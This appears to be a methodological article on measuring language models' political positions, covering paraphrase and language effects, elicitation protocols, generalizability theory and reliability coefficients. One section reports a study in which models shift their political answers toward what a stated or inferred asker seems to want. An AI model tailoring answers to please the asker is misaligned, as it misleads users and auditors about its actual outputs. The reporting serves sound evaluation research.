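Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024), in *Yes, no, maybe?*, used 500 paraphrases of each Political Compass statement, or 31,000 prompts for the whole test. Some models were very stable overall, but certain paraphrases reversed even their answers. Stability also varied considerably between items within the same model, so a single stability figure can hide items on which the model's answer is close to arbitrary. Models tended to agree more with statements that had a positive tone, so if most paraphrases of a statement are more positive than the original, averaging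 over them will shift the result towards agreement.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) made the results more stable by putting answers from a human survey into the prompt before the question. This also changes what the score measures, because the model answers with other people's opinions in its prompt.

Wording seems to matter more than generation settings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found significant effects of prompt phrasing, but little effect of temperature on average scores in small open models.

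### Fourteen languages and three ways of answering

The September 2026 study by Debevc and colleagues covered four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in 14 languages. They drew the 300 combinations of conditions for each model so that every option of a condition appeared about equally often, which meant about 21 times for each language.

They also ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Storing the numbers inside a model with fewer digits, called quantization, saves memory. In the larger models, quantization had the smallest effect of all the conditions. Language had one of the largest, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German, so the shifts were not confined to languages with little training text.

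The study compared three elicitation protocols, or procedures for getting an answer:

- **Direct multiple choice.** The model writes nothing, and the researchers read off the probabilities that it assigns to the four options.
- **Standard chat.** The model first writes a reply in its own words and then chooses the option that fits it.
- **Chat with reasoning.** The model works through the question at length before replying. Only the Qwen models could do this.

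On average, standard chat produced scores 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than direct multiple choice, but both 95% intervals included zero. Chat with reasoning differed by 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons are uncertain because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, all in English.

The comparison of Qwen with and without reasoning has many more matched prompts. With reasoning, the scores were less sensitive to the prompt. The SD across prompts typically fell to 56% of its value without reasoning on the social axis and to 85% on the economic axis. But the average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). Closer agreement between prompts does not show which position describes the model better. The two modes also ran with different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

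### Five models in English, Spanish and French

In an October 2026 study of how language affects comparisons between models, Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, four times each.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
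| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

All five models stayed on the left in every language, but their order changed. Between English and Spanish, four of the ten pairs of models switched order on each axis. Between English and French, four pairs switched on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

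If we treat the English and French versions as equivalent forms, the correlation between the models' economic scores is −0.02, so the English scores don't predict the models' order in French. The social correlation is 0.86, but this depends entirely on GPT-3.5, the least libertarian model in both languages. Among the other four models, the correlation is −0.93, and their order in French is almost the reverse of their order in English, though four models are far too few for a precise estimate.

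Rerun noise can't explain the largest shifts. GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 points further right in French than in English, and the SD of that difference across the four runs was 1.1. The official translations can't explain the overall pattern either. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeatedly resampled the items to check that a few statements weren't responsible for the shifts, and 13 shifts persisted. When they replaced the official translations with new machine translations, 12 of the 13 kept their direction and still passed the check.

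Rewording had a larger effect on some results. The researchers paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the official versions, but this difference disappeared with the paraphrases and with a different political test.

The paraphrases also moved the English economic scores of four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, even though the answers to the original and reworded items had a pooled correlation of 0.92. A high correlation does not guarantee that two versions give the same score, because a few changes in the same direction are enough to move it. Moving the answer to an economic item one option to the right shifts the score by about 0.37 points on average. Five such changes would shift it by nearly two points, while the other 57 answers would keep the correlation high. The two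 sets of answers came from separate sessions, so the wording may not be the only cause of the shift.

Other studies disagree about how much language matters. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt. Larger models had more pairs of languages with significantly different scores. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found very few differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

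Weeber and colleagues used the 239 voting advice statements and extended the tests of Ceron and colleagues. Each statement had six versions, each version went into 12 prompts, and each prompt got 30 answers, for a total of 516,240 answers per model and language. Of the 15 models they screened, they compared languages only for the six multilingual ones that met their robustness criteria. This selection may partly explain the small differences between languages, because a model whose answers change with any rewording will probably change them in translation too. The choice of statements may also have contributed, since voting advice applications ask about concrete policies, while the Political Compass Test includes slogans that are harder to translate.

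### How consistent are people?

Röttger and colleagues wrote that the instability they found was clearly larger than anyone could reasonably expect from people, but they did not test people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 150 US participants on three psychological tests, of sexism, racism and morality, using the original wording and a reworded version. None of these tests measures political ideology, although the racism test covers a politically divisive subject.

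On the reworded items, most models were about as consistent as people. All the exceptions were on the racism test. The one- and four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 fell below the human range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, in one.

The standard was lenient, however, because Jung and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent only if it would be an extreme outlier among the participants. The cutoff was the consistency that three quarters of participants exceeded, minus one and a half times the width of the middle half of the distribution. If the middle half of people kept between 60% and 80% of their answers, for example, a model would fail only if it kept fewer than 30%. But the participants answered both versions in one session, so some may have remembered and repeated their first answers, which would make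 the standard stricter.

Reversing the order of the answer options affected the models much more. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% on the sexism test. Jung and colleagues did not reverse the options for their participants, but they cite earlier research showing that doing so has little or no effect on people.

Even replacing "Your answer:" with "Your answer?" changed some responses, though most models kept at least 75% of them on average. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, because the models ran at their default temperatures. A model that picks one option 85% of the time and another 15% of the time gives the same answer in two runs of an identical prompt only about 75% of the time. To isolate the effect of the punctuation, we would need to know how many answers change when the same prompt is run twice.

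### Does a changed answer mean there is no position?

Some people conclude from results like these that language models have no political positions at all. The argument has three premises:

1. A respondent has a position on an issue only if it gives the same answer whenever someone asks the same question.
2. A statement and its paraphrase ask the same question.
3. Language models answer statements and their paraphrases differently.

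Therefore, language models have no political positions.

How well the second premise holds depends on the paraphrases. It is safest for Röttger and colleagues, who kept the statements unchanged and varied only the question before them. It is weaker for machine-generated paraphrases that nobody has checked. Ceron and colleagues had native speakers read a sample of 60 paraphrases, and *Measuring LLMs Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* used five human-validated paraphrases for each of 200 questions.

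Some changes in wording clearly create a different question. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures a model's stance on politicians' social media posts by asking about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. Someone can agree with a politician's claim without supporting their plan, so a model can answer these questions differently without being inconsistent.

In one of the prefixes they tested, Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this prefix raised the social score of all 12 model variants by 0.6 to 3.1 points. But it is close to an instruction to agree with the statement, so we should expect a model that follows instructions to change its answer.

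The third premise is true of some items and false of others. For Mistral and GPT-3.5, most items kept the same answer under all ten wordings. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with five prompting techniques and found that prompting could change some of their positions. So the argument shows at most that a model lacks a position on particular issues. It may not show even that at a temperature of zero, where a tiny change in probability can reverse the answer.

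The first premise is too strict, because people would fail it too. The six students in the study by Ceron and colleagues had a kappa of 0.90 on paraphrases, so even they changed some answers. We don't usually say that a person has no political views because they answered one reworded question differently. A more reasonable premise would require the answers to be mostly the same, and by that standard many models have positions on many issues. Models compare less well with people on negated statements and reversed options.

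Another reply is to define a model's position as its average score over many wordings. This works if the wordings produce similar scores. If the SD between wordings is 0.8 points, the average of ten randomly chosen wordings has a standard error of 0.8 / √10 = 0.25 points and predicts the score under a new wording fairly well. But the average is misleading for the model that scores −4 with one version and +4 with the other. Its average of zero makes it look centrist, though zero is four points from both scores. Researchers who report an average should therefore also report the spread across wordings and which wordings they used.

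*PReSS* (2025) treats direction and firmness as separate properties. It challenges a model with arguments and classifies its stance on each topic as stable left, unstable left, stable right or unstable right. The results varied substantially across 12 models and 19 topics. Classifying each topic separately avoids an all-or-nothing conclusion about a model, which can have a firm position on one topic and a weak one on another.

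But resisting an argument is different from answering paraphrases consistently. A model might give the same answer to every neutral rewording and still change it when given a good argument. Another might keep its answer in a debate only because it tends to repeat what it has already written in the conversation. We can call a model's position stable in general only if it passes both kinds of test.

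### Errors that no repetition reveals

Paraphrases, like reruns, cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) looked for an error of this kind, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Political questionnaires look like research, so a model might infer that a researcher is asking and adjust its answers to suit. They put political questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied only what the asker said about themselves.

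On 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans in the US, the researchers checked which party's supporters each model's answers resembled more.

| What the asker says | Share of questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university…" | within 5 percentage points of the share above |
| "As a progressive Democrat…" | 85–93% |
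| "As a conservative Republican…" | 14–43% |

On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican. Five of the six models moved from left to right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the likely asker when the prompt gave no identity. In 94% of 353 responses, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test with 30 questions, the models had to name the answer that the asker wanted to hear. They named the answer favoured by Democrats 75% of the time when the prompt gave no identity, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

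The study shows that a stated identity can change the answers. It is less clear how much of the usual left-wing score depends on an inference about who is asking. Mentioning a university researcher changed almost nothing, which could mean that the models already answered as if a researcher were asking, or that they ignored this detail. The answer that a model names as the one the asker wants may also just be the one it would give anyway.

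Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that the models adapted to their audience. But the shift is calculated from the starting score. If the conservative identity brought all the models to a similar point, those that started further left would have to move further, whatever the reason. The correlation is also based on only six models.

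Hundreds of reruns and paraphrases would not have exposed this effect, because each would still have looked like a questionnaire from a researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel found it only by changing something that most studies keep constant.

A questionnaire can also give consistent results without predicting how a model behaves in other tasks. Jung and colleagues compared models' test scores with their behaviour in practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with better test scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low score for sexism, but its letters for female candidates were full of words about warmth and kindness, which can count against women applying for management jobs.

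## How many runs, wordings and items a score needs

Generalizability theory splits the variance of a score by source, so researchers can work out whether adding runs, wordings or items would reduce the error most. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, with tests and ratings of people in mind. Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term, which generalizability theory divides into variance components, one for each condition of the test and one for each combination of conditions.

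Researchers first run a generalizability study, in which they vary the conditions and estimate the variance components. They then use these components in a decision study to calculate how reliable a score would be with other numbers of runs, wordings and items.

### The components

Suppose every model answers every item in every wording several times, and we code the answers so that higher numbers are further right. Each answer is then the overall average plus eight effects. The last column of the table gives the divisor for each effect's variance when we average over w wordings, i items and r runs of each item in each wording.

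| Component | What it means | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | Some models are further right than others on average | none |
| Wording (W) | A wording moves all models the same way | w |
| Item (I) | An item draws more right-wing answers from all models | i |
| Wording × item (WI) | A wording moves all models on certain items | w × i |
| Model × wording (MW) | A wording moves some models more than others | w |
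| Model × item (MI) | A model is further right on some items than its average suggests | i |
| Model × wording × item (MWI) | A wording moves certain models on certain items | w × i |
| Run (R) | The same model answers the same prompt differently | w × i × r |

These divisors apply when each item is sent in a separate request. If the model gives all its answers in one output, a whole run may lean left or right, and adding items does not average out that lean.

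The model component is the signal. Which of the others count as error depends on how we use the score, and Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, sets out a coefficient for each use. A relative decision compares models that answered the same items in the same wordings. Shifts common to all models cancel, which leaves

relative error = MW/w + MI/i + MWI/(w × i) + R/(w × i × r)

An absolute decision concerns the level of the score, such as whether a model is left of zero, or further left than a score that someone else obtained with other wordings. Common shifts then matter too:

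absolute error = relative error + W/w + I/i + WI/(w × i)

In both cases, the coefficient is the share of variance that comes from the models:

coefficient = M / (M + error)

Kishore's tutorial covers using language models to rate texts, so the texts take the place of M and the rating models are one of the conditions. In its simulated data, repeated ratings with the same model and prompt agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. When differences between prompts and rating models also counted as error, the coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 for relative decisions and 0.67 for absolute ones.

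### Twenty runs of one wording, or two runs of ten

If a questionnaire has a fixed set of items, only wordings and runs cause error. In an invented example, the variance of the total score is 4 between models, 1 for model × wording and 0.25 for runs. The smallest detectable difference is again 1.96 × √2 × SEM, but the SEM is now the square root of the relative error variance.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Relative error | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
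|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 + 0.25/1 = 1.25 | 0.76 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 1/1 + 0.25/20 = 1.01 | 0.80 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4 + 0.25/20 = 0.26 | 0.94 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 2 | 1/10 + 0.25/20 = 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.7 points |

The last four designs all use 20 runs. With a single wording, the coefficient cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, however many runs we add, because more runs do not reduce the model × wording variance. Dividing the same 20 runs among ten wordings reduces the smallest detectable difference from 2.8 points to 0.9.

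The invented ratio of four to one between wording and run variance is plausible. The earlier estimates, an SD of 0.8 points between wordings for Mistral 7B and an SEM of 0.43 points for reruns, imply a variance ratio of about 3.5, although they come from different models and studies.

Twenty wordings with one run each give the smallest error, but if a model's score differs between two wordings, we can't tell whether the wording or the random draw caused the difference. We can still estimate the total error from the spread of the scores, but not how much of it more runs would remove. With one wording and one run, we can't estimate even the total error.

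Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that a single run is not enough to estimate the noise in a benchmark where language models grade other models' answers. Anand therefore repeated every judgment three times. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate the highest-order interaction from pure error.

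A repeated request may return a stored copy of an earlier reply instead of a new one. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models kept such copies, and 99.8% of the repeats were at first identical to the last character. The run variance looked like zero until the identifiers attached to the replies showed that they were copies.

New wordings also cost more than reruns, because someone has to write them and check that they mean the same thing. If each wording costs as much as k runs, the best number of runs per wording is

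√(k × run variance / model × wording variance)

With the invented components and k = 16, this gives √(16 × 0.25) = 2 runs of each wording. If preparing wordings takes no extra resources, one run of each is the most efficient, though estimating the noise is then a problem.

The table overstates the smallest detectable difference between two versions of the same model that answer the same wordings. A wording that shifts the old version's score unusually far left will often do the same to the new version's, and that shared error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If the two versions' wording effects correlate at 0.8, only a fifth of the model × wording variance remains in the comparison. The smallest detectable difference then falls to 1.3 points with one wording and 20 runs, and to 0.5 points with ten wordings and two runs each.

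Anand prefers the smallest detectable difference to the coefficient because only the coefficient depends on the variance between models, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen models. In Anand's data, the smallest detectable difference was uncertain by about 7% in either direction, and the variance between models by more than 100%. Political studies often compare five or ten models, so their coefficients are even less certain.

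### Are the items the whole test or a sample?

So far we have treated the items as fixed. We could also treat them as a sample from all the statements that someone might have written about the same subject. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for benchmarks, separating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The confidence interval for the second is wider because it also includes the variation from which questions were sampled. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly across that wider population.

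The model × item component reflects a model's unusual answers to particular items. The formulas count it as part of the model's true score if the items are fixed, but as error if the items are a sample, because other items would have produced different answers.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues published figures for both views. Mistral Large's economic score was 1.31 points further left in French than in English. The SD of that shift across the four runs was 0.315, so its standard error is 0.315 / √4 = 0.16. With only four runs, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from −1.8 to −0.8, so the shift is clear on these 18 items.

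To see how much the result depended on the choice of items, the researchers resampled the 18 economic items with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the shift each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −3.2 to +0.9, so with other items of the same kind the shift might have vanished or changed direction.

The second interval would narrow with more items, but barely with more runs. Its width implies a standard error of about 1.05 points with 18 items, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. A shift of 1.31 points is significant only if the standard error is below 1.31 / 1.96 = 0.67. That would take about 18 × (1.05 / 0.67)² = 44 economic items, more than twice as many as the Political Compass Test has.

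Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not treat these intervals as ordinary sampling error, because nobody drew the 62 items at random from a larger collection. That caution is reasonable, but many conclusions in this literature go beyond the 62 items. The narrower interval is right for the claim that a model scores −5.7 on the Political Compass Test, because the items are fixed. The claim that a model is economically left-wing covers taxes, trade and welfare in general, so the wider interval is closer to the truth, though it may still be too narrow if the test's writers favoured certain kinds of statement.

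### Components estimated for language models

In 2026, several researchers estimated variance components for language models, mostly for ratings and benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared very different tasks. One was AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether other models' replies are acceptable. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. The table shows the main shares of the variance of the average score.

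| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Judge | 43.8% | no judge |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | no judge |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% | no judge |
| Item × tested model | not estimated | 10.5% |
| Wording | under 0.5% on its own | 2.7% including interactions |

The best way to spend a budget therefore depends on the task. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, the budget should go to more questions first.

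The small wording share on MMLU depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing used four, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%. The same problem arises in a political questionnaire when a prompt lets a model avoid choosing an option, so researchers should decide which wordings are acceptable before they see the results.

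Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks that ranked 17 models. The published intervals covered only variation between reruns, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software the models worked through, they overlapped for every pair. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower limit on the uncertainty. Political scores reported with an SD from repeated runs should be read the same way.

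Anand's study, unlike Messing's safety analysis, treats the tested models as the object of measurement, as a political study would. Anand found that using a single judge limits reliability, just as using a single wording does in the example above. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, the coefficient with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items the models answered. That figure is based on nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80.

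With 30 items, one judge and one run, Anand's smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. But the median improvement in a sample of published papers was 0.28 points. In an audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a model's safety score would generalize to other benchmarks and other scaffolds, meaning the software around the model. With five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, so a model that did well on one safety benchmark often did worse on another. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to only 0.51.

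Averaging over several models can make a score worse if the models share an error. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared 16 language models' ratings of school lessons with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to the models, and the combined ratings matched pupils' learning less well.

### A calculation for political scores

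There seems to be no published generalizability coefficient for language models' own answers to a political questionnaire. Messing's political application concerns models that label content by its political leaning. Debevc and colleagues come closest with the Political Compass Test. They divided the variance of each model's score into two parts:

total variance = average variance of the score under one prompt + variance of the expected score between prompts

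They then split the second part among the conditions they had varied. But they analysed each model separately, so their breakdown has no component for differences between models and gives no coefficient. They also sampled only 300 of the 14 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 13,440 possible combinations, even without counting personas. That is enough to estimate the effect of each condition, but not every interaction between conditions.

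The results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues for five models in three languages allow a rough calculation, with language in the place of wording. On the economic axis, three times the variance of the models' overall averages is 4.61. After removing the average effects of model and language, the 15 combinations of model and language have a remaining variance of 1.93. The average variance between the four runs is 0.18. The components follow:

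- model: (4.61 − 1.93) / 3 = 0.89
- model × language: 1.93 − 0.18/4 = 1.88
- run: 0.18

The same steps give 2.95, 1.84 and 0.08 on the social axis. The estimate for language itself, a shift common to all models, is slightly negative on both axes. The usual practice is to count such an estimate as zero.

| Design | Economic coefficient | Social coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One language, 4 runs | 0.32 | 0.61 |
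| One language, 100 runs | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Three languages, 4 runs each | 0.58 | 0.83 |

These coefficients apply to claims about a model's position across languages in general. If the claim covers only the average of English, Spanish and French, the languages are fixed and the model × language variance no longer counts as error. The economic coefficient for the third design then rises from 0.58 to 0.99 on the same data. Anyone who reports the higher figure should state that it applies only to those three languages.

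The estimates depend heavily on GPT-3.5, whose scores are far from those of the other models. Without it, the estimated variance between models is negative on both axes, and the coefficients for languages in general drop to zero. A calculation with five models can show that extra runs help little here, but it can't give a coefficient that applies to other groups of models.

### Separating error from real change

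A score can differ between two dates because the measurement was noisy or because the respondent changed. In a panel study, where the same people answer at several dates, two dates are not enough to tell these apart. If the scores correlate at 0.72, the questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.72, with nobody's relative position changing. Or it might have a reliability of 0.80, with true positions that correlate at 0.90 between the dates, since 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

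The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third date can settle the question. If the questionnaire is equally reliable each time, the three correlations between observed scores are

r₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

Here stability is the correlation between true positions at two dates. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

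reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If scores from neighbouring dates correlate at 0.72 and scores from the first and third dates correlate at 0.648, reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.80 and stability over each interval is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. This calculation can separate real change from measurement error because real change accumulates between the first and third dates, while measurement error affects every pair of dates equally.

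The method assumes that errors are unrelated from one date to the next, which fails if respondents remember and repeat their earlier answers. It also assumes that a person's position at the first date affects their position at the third only through their position at the second, which fails if people drift away from their usual views and later return to them.

Researchers don't need a third test date for a language model if they can use a frozen snapshot, a dated version that its developer no longer alters. The model can't change between two runs on the same day, so stability is exactly 1 and the correlation between the runs, across a group of models, is the reliability. A public chatbot may not be frozen, because the company can change the model behind the name. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore recorded the exact model identifier returned with every answer.

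To measure change between versions, researchers can give both the same wordings and subtract the scores wording by wording. Suppose the new version is 0.7 points further right on average across ten wordings, and the ten differences have an SD of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6 / √10 = 0.19, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.1 points. This SD already includes both run noise and any wording effects that the versions don't share. A comparison on a single wording, like the earlier one of Grok 4.1 and 4.2, gives only one difference, so its standard error can't be estimated this way.

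A real change between models can also appear in only some conditions, such as certain languages. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, the economic score moved left between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 by 0.06 points in English, 2.3 points in Spanish and 6.6 points in French. Someone who tested only in English would have concluded that the two models had the same economic position.

Anand's study checked for false alarms by collecting two further sets of answers from 12 of the systems under identical settings and treating them as if they came from different systems. The true difference within each group was zero, so any significant difference was a mistake. A political study could do the same by splitting the runs of one snapshot into an "old" and a "new" version. If much more than 5% of such comparisons show a significant change, the analysis's error estimate is too small. This has to happen while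 the snapshot is still available, because nobody can test a version with new wordings or items after its developer withdraws it.

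## Whether the items of a scale measure one thing

A score can be repeatable even if its items have nothing to do with each other. Adding a person's height in centimetres to their year of birth would give almost the same number every time, but the total wouldn't measure anything. The sum of a model's answers on taxes, trade and welfare makes sense as a measure of one economic position only if those answers tend to go together.

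Internal consistency is how strongly answers to a scale's items vary together across respondents. It is high if respondents who give right-wing answers on taxes also tend to give them on trade and welfare. Before calculating it, researchers reverse the scoring of some items so that a high score indicates the same political direction on every item. The usual measures are Cronbach's α and McDonald's ω.

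### Cronbach's α

For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

The variance of the total is the sum of the item variances plus twice the covariance (the unstandardized correlation) of every pair of items. If the items are unrelated, the covariances are zero, so the fraction is 1 and α is 0. If each respondent gives the same answer to every item, the total is k times one item and its variance is k² times that item's variance. The fraction is then 1/k and α is 1.

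When all items have the same variance, α depends only on k and on r, the mean correlation between items:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with a mean correlation of 0.30 give a standardized Cronbach's alpha of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. But 62 items with a mean correlation of 0.05 give 3.1 / 4.05 = 0.77, which is also above the usual threshold of 0.7. At a correlation of 0.05, answers to one item explain 0.25% of the variance in answers to another.

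The Political Compass Test has two scales, so α should be calculated for each. In the scoring that Levy Yeyati and colleagues set out, 18 of the 62 items count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. For α to reach 0.7, the mean correlation between items must be about 0.115 on the economic scale and just over 0.05 on the social scale.

A high α in a long scale shows that another set of items from the same pool would rank the respondents in a similar order, because adding up many items averages out the peculiarities of each. It doesn't show that the items share a single trait. When calculated from a single run, α is the relative coefficient of generalizability theory for a design in which only the items vary.

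Suppose nine of a scale's 18 items are about taxes and the other nine are about trade. Suppose also that items on the same subject correlate at 0.40 and items on different subjects do not correlate. The mean correlation over all 153 pairs is then 0.19, so α is 0.81, although the scale measures two unrelated things. A respondent who is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on trade could get the same total as one with the opposite views.

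### McDonald's ω

McDonald's ω starts from a factor model, which treats each answer as partly the result of a trait that the items share and partly specific to the item. An item's loading is its correlation with the shared trait. With one trait and standardized answers,

ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²))

In this model, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Ten items that correlate at 0.30 could therefore each have a loading of √0.30 ≈ 0.55. The square of the summed loadings is then 30 and the item-specific variance is 10 × 0.70 = 7, so ω is 30 / 37 = 0.81, the same as α. If the loadings differ, α is lower than ω. For example, five loadings of 0.9 and five of 0.2 give an ω of 0.84 and an α of 0.80.

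For scales with several factors, researchers report two versions of ω. Total ω counts the variance from every factor that items share, while hierarchical ω (ωₕ) counts only the variance from a general factor that all the items share. In the example of taxes and trade, total ω is 0.86 but ωₕ is zero.

So ωₕ is the better indicator of whether a scale measures one thing, as most item response models assume it does. However, researchers have to estimate the loadings first, and those estimates are imprecise with only a few dozen language models.

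### What counts as a respondent

In a survey of people, each row of the data is one person. With language models, researchers have to decide what a row is, and the meaning of α depends on that choice.

If each row is a different model, α shows whether the models that are further right on one item are also further right on the others. This is closest to how α is used with people.

If the rows are reruns of one model, they differ only by chance. When each item is sent in a separate request, the random draws are independent, so the expected α is zero even if the model's opinions are perfectly consistent with one another. If the model gives the same answers on every run, the item variances and the variance of the total are all zero, so α is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

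This can happen even with sampling switched on. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models 15 questionnaires about authoritarianism ten times each, at each model's recommended or default settings. YandexGPT 5 Lite gave the same answers in all ten repetitions of two questionnaires, one with 41 items and one with six. Its α is undefined for both, although its answers were perfectly stable.

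Some researchers create variation by changing the prompt. For *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave each model personality questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, such as one of a person who works in an animal shelter. They explain that they could not have analysed reliability without this variation. The resulting α describes how consistently a model answers across many assigned roles, not how consistently it answers without a role.

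Simulated respondents can also produce a high α because they lack individuality. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) asked a model to answer questions about retirement as particular people. When the prompt contained only demographic facts, the simulated people's answers were internally consistent but too similar across people.

Another option is to pool the reruns of several models. The covariance between two items then has two parts:

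pooled covariance = average covariance within models + covariance of the models' averages

Suppose a scale has ten items, and half the variance of each answer comes from differences between models and half from differences between runs. The table shows two situations with the same pooled α. In one, some models are consistently further right than others. In the other, a model's position on one item is unrelated to its positions on the others, but each run leans left or right as a whole, which can happen when a model writes all its answers in one output.

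| Why the items correlate | Pooled correlation | Pooled α | Correlation of model averages | α from model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models differ in overall position | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Whole runs lean left or right | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can't distinguish these situations from the pooled figure. Pooling also overstates the sample size, because ten reruns of one model are not ten independent respondents. Researchers can avoid both problems by averaging each model's runs and then calculating α from one row per model. They can report run-to-run stability separately, as *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) does for simulated respondents.

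### Fifteen questionnaires on authoritarianism

Einwiller and colleagues' benchmark, released in June 2026, contains the most detailed published figures on a subject close to political ideology. It measures obedience to authority, attachment to traditional norms and support for punishing people whom the authorities disapprove of. All 15 questionnaires come from research on people. In the closed format, models responded to each statement by choosing an option on an agreement scale. In the open format, they reasoned in their own words, and three other models rated whether the text agreed with the statement.

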